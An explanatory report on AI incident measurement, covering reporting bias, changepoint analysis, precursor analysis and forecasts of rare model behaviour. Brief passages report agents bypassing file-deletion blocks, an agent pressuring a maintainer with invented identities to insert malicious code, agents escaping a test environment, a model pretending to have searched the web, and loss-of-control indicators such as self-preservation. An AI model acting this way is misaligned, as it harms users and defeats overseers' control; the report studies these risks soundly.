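The tests compare models on the same kind of conversation, which avoids the changes in reporting that distort news counts. The evidence supports a fall in ChatGPT's harm rate and, more weakly, a fall for chatbots in general, but it does not support treating 4 million as a reliable count of harms.

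### When does a reporting bias cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because stable biases cancel. If records are the product of exposure, harm rate and recording probability, as set out at the start, then comparing two periods gives

$$\frac{\text{records}_2/\text{exposure}_2}{\text{records}_1/\text{exposure}_1} = \frac{\text{harm rate}_2}{\text{harm rate}_1} \times \frac{\text{recording probability}_2}{\text{recording probability}_1}$$

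If the recording probability is 2% in both periods, the last fraction is 1. The comparison is correct on average, even though 98% of harms go unrecorded and nobody knows the recording probability.

The chatbot case shows how a change in the probability of reporting can distort estimates of harm. Matches in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold while exposure tripled, so the harm rate would have doubled if reporting had stayed constant. The proxies suggest that it nearly halved. If so, the number of matches per million undesired conversations rose from about 0.8 to 3.

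Public attention can reverse the direction of a recorded trend. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In California's official records, Cruise's collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports that vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the next six months, and attributes the rise to press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but the database showed no drop.

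New legal duties to report incidents also raise the count, even if harm hasn't risen. New York's law will require reports from large AI developers from January 2027, so a jump in reports that year would be weak evidence that their models had become more dangerous. Better detectors have the same effect. If a developer's monitor improves from 30% recall to 60%, it will find twice as many failures in unchanged traffic. Running the new monitor over the old logs as well would make the two periods comparable.

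Reporting bias can also distort a trend when reporting rates stay the same. Suppose a database records 50% of serious harms and 1% of minor ones. In year 1 there are 10 serious and 1,000 minor harms, and in year 2 there are 20 serious and 1,000 minor ones. Total harms rise by 1%, but expected records rise from 15 to 20, or by a third. False entries distort trends too. If a database contains 20 false entries every year while genuine ones double from 10 to 20, its total rises by only a third.

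Self-driving cars are the easiest case because companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. The simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

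The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it depends on Waymo's share of all self-driving miles, which the two available estimates put at 49% and 68%. These give a 2025 total of roughly 234 million or 137 million miles and a crash rate of 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate. If reporting alone explained the fall, the share of crashes that companies report would have to have dropped by about 42%. An analyst should therefore check whether the reporting rules changed between the two years, because ending the requirement to report minor property damage could remove many crashes from the record.

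### A test against California's crash records

The public-health study examined whether an incident database can reveal the state of a risk without such official data. Health agencies often describe an epidemic in phases when case counts are unreliable, and the study does the same for AI incidents. It distinguishes six phases:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion
- endemic and unmitigated
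- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

A program assigned a phase to each month based on how far the month's count was from the average and whether counts had been rising over three months. The study ran it separately on vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database and on the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars.

The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. The simple form of kappa, which ignores how far apart two phases are, gives

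$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.062$$

Delays do not explain such weak agreement, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction produced no significant correlation.

Part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while California recorded at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could never match. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, when about eight matches would be expected by chance. (The study dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.)

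The two records also cover different events. The database's 75 vehicle incidents include some involving Tesla cars with human drivers, some outside California, and one involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. The records might have agreed better if they had covered more of the same events. But the database never had more than four incidents in a month, so its counts could hardly have tracked a series that reached 22.

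*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* argues that people can get more from the same reports than the program did. The researchers read the database entries, without using the official mileage, and picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. Two of these dates fall within six months of shifts in the state's collision data. This is a weak test, because the researchers knew the industry's history and nobody compared them with readers who did not. The paper's summary accordingly presents the phases as a way to structure expert judgement, not replace it.

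### How changepoint analysis works

The study found those shifts in the collision data with changepoint analysis, which looks for the moments when a series moves to a new level. Suppose a database records 1, 2, 1, 2, 5, 6, 5 and 6 incidents in eight successive months. The method divides the series into segments and chooses the division with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{segments}} \; \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{segment}} (x_t - \bar x_{\text{segment}})^2 \; + \; \rho \times \text{number of changepoints}$$

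Here $x_t$ is the count in month $t$, $\bar x_{\text{segment}}$ is the average monthly count in the segment containing that month, and $\rho$ is the penalty for each changepoint. Without the penalty, making every month its own segment would minimize the objective.

With no changepoint, the average is 3.5 and the squared differences from it add up to 34. A changepoint after the fourth month gives averages of 1.5 and 5.5 and reduces that sum to 2. Adding the penalty of 3 brings the total to 5. A second changepoint would reduce the sum by less than 1 but add another 3 to the penalty, so the method stops at one. A higher penalty gives fewer changepoints.

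The method shows when the recorded numbers shifted, but not why. A new law, a more dangerous product or a new volunteer who submits many articles could each produce the same shift.

Using the same penalty for both vehicle records, the study found three changepoints in the database and five in California's reports. Only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The other shifts in California's reports, in early 2020, late 2021 and August 2023, did not appear in the database.

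### Did deepfakes change in March 2022?

The study then applied changepoint analysis to 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025. It first estimated how many incidents to expect each month from three things:

- a curve over time
- the number of Google searches for "deepfake", as a measure of public attention
- the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given eight deepfake and voice-cloning tools, as a stand-in for exposure

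The study then looked for changepoints in the gap between actual and expected incidents. Its main finding is that the gap jumped in March 2022 and averaged 0.43 standard deviations above normal for the next 43 months. The raw counts did not surge until 2023. The study concludes that deepfake risk rose permanently to a higher level.

Both the date and the permanence depend on the settings.

| Version | Start of the higher level |
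|---|---|
| Main analysis, where old stars lose half their weight in 24 months | March 2022 |
| Rerun with 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Rerun with 24 months | September 2021 |
| Main analysis with a lower penalty | January 2023 |

The third version uses the same 24 months as the main analysis but puts the shift six months earlier. In the last version, the higher level ends in January 2025. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before, but the gap was close to its long-run average because the number of GitHub stars had grown so much that the model predicted a count that high.

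The proposed cause does not fit the date well either. The study links March 2022 to the release of tools such as Roop, but its appendix describes Roop as triggering a viral explosion in 2023.

The gap also doesn't measure the level of risk. The expected number already includes a trend over time, so the gap shows only whether incidents ran above or below that trend. GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure, because they count people who bookmarked a program, and many people make deepfakes with commercial apps instead.

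No authority counts deepfake incidents, so none of these dates can be checked against an official record like California's collision reports. The study points out that a shift from a low level to a higher one appears under many settings. But several conclusions from the vehicle data were just as stable, even though the phases found there barely agreed with the official record. A stable pattern is really in the database, but it may not reflect what happened in the world.

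A change in reporting could produce the same pattern. According to the study, early deepfakes received less news coverage, which makes the years before 2022 look quieter than they were. Many incidents from before 2019 were recorded only years later, while half of those from after 2021 were recorded within a day.

The small number of incidents is another reason for doubt. The study attributes a significant reduction in deepfake risk to a TikTok policy of August 2020, based on a comparison of the three months before the policy with the three months after. For that time, the database held about one deepfake incident every three to five months, so each three-month period probably contained one incident or none.

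### The missing denominator

Santoro calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. He advised a joint project of the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact, whose members wrote both studies, so the three sources are not independent. Their shared conclusion is still easy to check, because anyone who disagrees could point to existing exposure data.

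For deepfakes, it is unclear even what the denominator for a rate of harm should be. Santoro suggests the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations where a file could do harm. These numbers can move in different directions. If a million people each made one harmless video, the rate of harm per file would fall, but people would be just as likely to be defrauded.

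For hiring, the right unit is clearer, but no one collects the data. More than 90% of employers that use applicant-tracking software rely on it for the first selection, according to a Harvard Business School report cited by Santoro. But employers do not have to disclose when they used AI in a decision, and the software companies do not publish how many applicants their software screens.

Even a complete count of screened applicants would need to be broken down by group. If software wrongly rejected 1% of applicants from a group that makes up 80% of the total and 6% of everyone else, the overall rate would be 2%, which looks harmless. Showing that AI caused the errors would also require a comparison with similar applications that people screened without it.

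Deliberate attacks are even harder to assess, because attackers do not report their attempts and victims rarely report failed ones. Mengesha and colleagues abstained in both attack cases in their appendix, and in a third case about police use of facial recognition.

| Harm | What the records show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks | 117 breaches, then 50, with or without AI | The number of attacks |
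| Money lost to deepfake investment scams | About 48,000 complaints of investment fraud to the FBI in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, with or without AI | The number of scam attempts |
| Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error | A few documented cases a year | The number of searches by state and local police |

Mengesha and colleagues treat the fall from 117 breaches to 50 as noise. The figures come from Verizon, whose contributors change from year to year, and most of the breaches in the financial sector were at firms of unknown size. Across the whole sector, breaches rose by 40%. Among large firms, 87% of the recorded incidents in the first year and 96% in the second were successful breaches. Attackers are unlikely to succeed that often. A firm that fends off an attack probably deals with it internally, so the failed attack never reaches Verizon.

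For investment scams, an analyst could use the 249 million US adults online as the denominator. That number has barely changed, so a 50% rise in complaints would mean a rise of about 50% in complaints per adult. But if scammers had made twice as many attempts, complaints per attempt would have fallen by a quarter. Complaints per adult would help a police force plan for more victims, while complaints per attempt would show whether people had become better at recognising deepfakes.

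Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts rose faster than losses, which would make the trend "mitigating", but they label it unclassifiable because they cannot measure the attempts. They also lack a consistent count of the harm. The FBI has no earlier figure to compare because it first reported separately on AI in its figures for 2025, when about 4,400 investment fraud complaints mentioned it. Even a second year of data might partly reflect how many victims had learned to recognise a deepfake after losing their money.

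## Do small failures show how likely serious ones are?

Small failures are much more common than serious ones, and their number can indicate the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet when both come from the same causes. Safety engineers in nuclear power and road traffic have methods that rely on this. Researchers have also forecast rare outputs of language models from small samples, with mixed results. Nobody appears to have shown that minor misbehaviour by AI systems predicts a loss of control over them.

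### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known claim about small and serious accidents comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he claimed in a 1931 book that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many took the ratio to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent serious ones.

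According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, Heinrich worked with about 1,500 organisations. But the 300 in his ratio of 300 to 29 to 1 was an estimate, because few firms recorded accidents that injured nobody. If they noticed only a third of these accidents, the true ratio would have been 900 to 29 to 1. His files have not been found, so nobody can check the figures. Judith Erickson, a safety consultant, told *Safety+Health* that calling his work "research" was questionable.

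Later counts gave other ratios. In 1969, Frank Bird used reports from 297 companies and arrived at 600 incidents without injury or damage, 30 with property damage and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury. Such counts form a triangle whenever small accidents outnumber serious ones, so the triangle does not show that small accidents predict serious ones.

A better test is whether workplaces with more small accidents later have more deaths. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health tested this with records from tens of thousands of mines between 2000 and 2012. The study's lead author told the trade magazine ISHN that lower-severity events in a mine helped predict a later fatal event in the same mine. This supports a link between small and serious accidents in mines, but not a fixed ratio.

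Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang reported in 2000 that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths. One possible reason is that careful airlines report more of their incidents.

### Why preventing small accidents may not prevent serious ones

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that the refinery's processes were safe. Most injuries at a refinery are falls, cuts and strains. Measures that prevent these, such as handrails and gloves, don't prevent a tower from being overfilled with fuel, which is what led to the explosion.

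The same could happen with coding agents. Suppose they cause 1,000 small deletions a year by misunderstanding vague instructions, and 10 by getting around a block on deleting files. If one misunderstanding in 10,000 and one bypass in 100 lead to a disaster, each cause produces 0.1 expected disasters a year. If the developer then prevents 90% of the misunderstandings, small deletions fall by 89%, but expected disasters fall by only 45%.

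Defenders of the triangle reply that Heinrich meant accidents of the same kind. On that reading, falls from ladders show the risk of a fatal fall from a ladder, and analysts should not count them together with cut fingers. An analyst who counted the bypasses separately would see that all 10 remained.

Small and serious accidents can also share an indirect cause. Mine managers who tolerate broken handrails may also neglect roof supports, which would explain why small accidents predicted deaths in mines. But fixing only the handrails would then make a mine look safer without strengthening its roof.

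### How nuclear engineers score a near-miss

Precursor analysis avoids a general ratio by examining each near-miss separately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979. Its analysts estimate how likely an event was to end in damage to the reactor core, given what had already failed:

1. They treat every failure that happened as certain.
2. They give each safeguard that worked its usual chance of failing.
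3. They multiply these chances along each route to core damage and add up the routes.

Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start, but the second one works. If the second generator fails on 2% of starts, and staff would be too late to restore power in 10% of the cases where both fail, the probability of core damage was $0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$, or 1 in 500. If the first generator failed because of contaminated fuel that both share, the second might have had a 50% chance of failing, which raises the probability of core damage to 1 in 20.

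The commission calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The commission put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

Adding up each near-miss's probability of becoming serious gives the expected number of serious events. If a record contains 200 near-misses and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected number is 0.2. If the record holds only a quarter of all near-misses and the missing ones carried the same risk, there were 800 in total and the expected number is 0.8. Including the missing near-misses raises the chance of at least one serious event from 18% to 55%.

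The result depends on what the near-misses were like:

| Assumption | Expected serious events |
|---|---|
| All 200 recorded, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance | 0.2 |
| Only a quarter recorded, the others alike | 0.8 |
| Only a quarter recorded, the others each with a 1 in 10,000 chance | 0.26 |
| All 200 recorded, 199 with a 1 in 10,000 chance and one with a 1 in 10 chance | 0.12 |

In the last row, one near-miss accounts for more than four-fifths of the risk. A database that counted the 200 events without describing them would not show this.

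The outcomes alone cannot confirm the 1 in 1,000 figure. By the rule of three, 200 near-misses without a serious event are compatible with a chance of up to 1.5% each, which would mean three expected serious events among the 200. The probabilities have to come from knowledge of the safeguards, and even nuclear safety experts have disagreed about such probabilities. In 1982, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. A review by the nuclear industry's safety institute put the rate about 30 times lower.

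No precursor analysis of this kind appears to exist for AI incidents, although some cases would suit it. In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer noticed and refused. An analyst would need to know how often maintainers accept such code and how many people would then install it. Experiments could measure the acceptance rate, but results from one project might not apply to others.

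### Estimating crashes from near-collisions

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually high or low values, requires a measurement of how close each event came to disaster, rather than a failure rate for each safeguard. Traffic engineers often use the time between one car leaving a spot and another car on a crossing path reaching it, with zero meaning a collision.

An analyst films a junction, notes the closest miss in each hour and fits a curve to these hourly values. With the simplest curve, named after Emil Gumbel, the probability of a crash in any hour is

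$$P(\text{crash}) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-m/s}\right) \approx e^{-m/s}$$

Here $m$ is the most common value of the hourly closest miss, and $s$ describes how widely the values spread. If $m$ is 2 seconds and $s$ is 0.2 seconds, the formula gives about 0.4 crashes a year. If $s$ is 0.25 seconds, it gives 2.9. Because an increase of 0.05 seconds in $s$ raises the estimate sevenfold, the analyst needs many hours of film to estimate $s$ precisely enough.

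Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko tested a more flexible version in 2006, using right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. The estimate fell within the range implied by past crash records at seven of them. The short filming period made the estimates very uncertain, which may explain why some of the other five fell outside the range. Their simulations suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as those from four years of crash records.

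The method assumes that near-collisions and crashes form one continuous series. This is reasonable if the same misjudged turn sometimes ends in a crash and sometimes avoids one by a second, but less so if most near-collisions involve alert drivers who brake late and most crashes involve drivers who never look up.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Many AI failures have no obvious measure of how close they came to happening, because an agent either deletes the database or does not. Language models, however, generate text by sampling from probabilities, so a prompt that almost always produces a refusal may still have a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) called this chance the elicitation probability and used it to measure how close a prompt is to producing such an answer.

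They ranked the test prompts by elicitation probability and extrapolated from the ten highest. If only one prompt in $n$ has an elicitation probability above $Q(n)$, their method assumes that at the dangerous end

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive numbers estimated from the test. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 exceeds $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. Ten times as many prompts reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If this continues, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-2.7}$ and one in 100,000 will exceed $10^{-1.8}$, or about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts without any dangerous answer could therefore warn of prompts that produce one about once in 60 attempts.

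Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes little compute.

| Forecasts of the most dangerous prompt | Extrapolation from the top ten | Simpler curve fitted to all prompts |
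|---|---|---|
| Average error (powers of ten) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts from larger tests were better, and 86% of those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

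The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as avoiding a shutdown. Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler curve. Developers would most need a forecast for questions where no test prompt had made the model favour the misaligned answer, but on those the method's average error was 14 points and the simpler curve's was 18.

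Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from real users and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models.

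This can happen when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. In an experiment where models had to keep a password secret, Schwarzer and Niekum made 0.32% of the prompts especially strong attacks. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Extrapolating from ordinary prompts cannot reveal an attack that works in a different way. The same objection applies to Heinrich's triangle, because minor and serious accidents can have different causes.

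Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by training the model so that the forecast became accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. An earlier version without a safeguard also made the forecast more accurate, but it raised the highest leak probability from about 11% to over 50%, so making a model more predictable doesn't necessarily make it safer.

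### Do such forecasts match real use?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of model misbehaviour with the rates seen after release. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply and used automated grading to count misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same grading to real conversations. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

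That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others and tend to stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, though they were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half. The worst forecast was for a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

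They also point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one would be about 10%. Their method predicts how often a behaviour will occur, not whether a common minor behaviour will lead to a rare serious one.

Importance sampling can estimate how often rarer outputs occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each of those 50 was 1,000 times less likely from the original model, the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is $50/500 \times 1/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. The estimate applies only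 to the prompts tested, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour in steps. Suppose 10% of answers exceed a first length, 10% of those exceed a second, and 30% of those exceed a third. The probability that an answer exceeds the third length is then $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.003$. The calculation is valid because every answer that exceeds the third length also exceeds the first two, whereas a serious accident can happen without a minor one first. Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts, so they do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

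### Do today's failures warn of a loss of control?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the behaviours in the incidents they collected from X as "concerning precursors to more serious scheming", though they found no catastrophic case. A link is plausible, since an agent that gets around a block to delete files might do the same when it controls a power grid. But their category of "scheming-related" behaviour already includes anything that may be a precursor, so finding such behaviour cannot show that it leads to something worse. They also acknowledge that better training could make models less inclined to scheme as they become more capable.

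The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has tried to turn such behaviours into a warning system. Intelligence agencies have long watched for signs of an attack, such as troop movements. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt this practice with seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation of people or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
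- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in new situations
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

They combine the indicators into six levels.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
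| 3 | Consistent patterns across real incidents, or at least two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, at least three indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues developed the system from four closed meetings of experts, follow-up interviews and two simulated crises. They do not report testing whether the indicators predict anything, and they could hardly have done so. They write that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist, so there are no past cases to compare with the warnings.

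Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report that all seven indicators have already appeared, so seeing them again gives little further warning unless someone measures how often each behaviour occurs. Some indicators are also very broad. For example, the researchers count insecure code as a sign of wrongly learned goals, although ordinary flaws in the training data could also explain it.

The levels are hard to apply consistently, even for careful analysts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated that summer's incidents at Level 2, including the attempt to insert malicious code. But it linked that attempt to three indicators, which the table lists as a sign of Level 4. The original scheme joins some criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear whether one sign is enough to assign a level.

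The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* states that loss of control happens incrementally. If so, small failures should provide some warning. But the same authors' February paper says only that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, and three summer incidents are too few to show whether it always does. If control could also fail abruptly, for example after a new model gains an ability that earlier ones lacked, a record with few or no small failures would be weak evidence that serious ones are unlikely.

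Researchers could model a test of the indicators on the mine study. They would define the indicators in advance, measure their rate per session for many AI products, and check whether products with higher rates later had serious incidents more often. They would have to account for differences in use and monitoring. The test would be much weaker than the one for mines, because there are only a few frontier developers and, so far, few serious incidents.

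### When a near-miss looks like proof of safety

A near-miss can also make people less careful. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge a space mission manager who made the same decisions in each case, but whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped disaster by luck. Participants rated the manager much the same after a lucky escape as after a success, and far better than after a failure.

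In another experiment, participants directed a rover on Mars and decided whether to keep driving when a dust storm threatened. Those who learned that earlier drives had ended without damage were more willing to take the risk. They treated good luck as a sign that the rover could withstand a storm.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that the way a near-miss is described affects people's willingness to take risks. People became more willing when it looked like a disaster that had been avoided, and more cautious when the description made clear how nearly the disaster had happened.

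The same bias could affect AI developers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had met the same obstacle as the agents that broke into Hugging Face but had given up. An engineer could have taken those failed attempts as proof that the test environment was secure, or as a warning that a more persistent model might get out. A programmer who restores a deleted file from a backup may also conclude that the setup works and see no reason to report the deletion.
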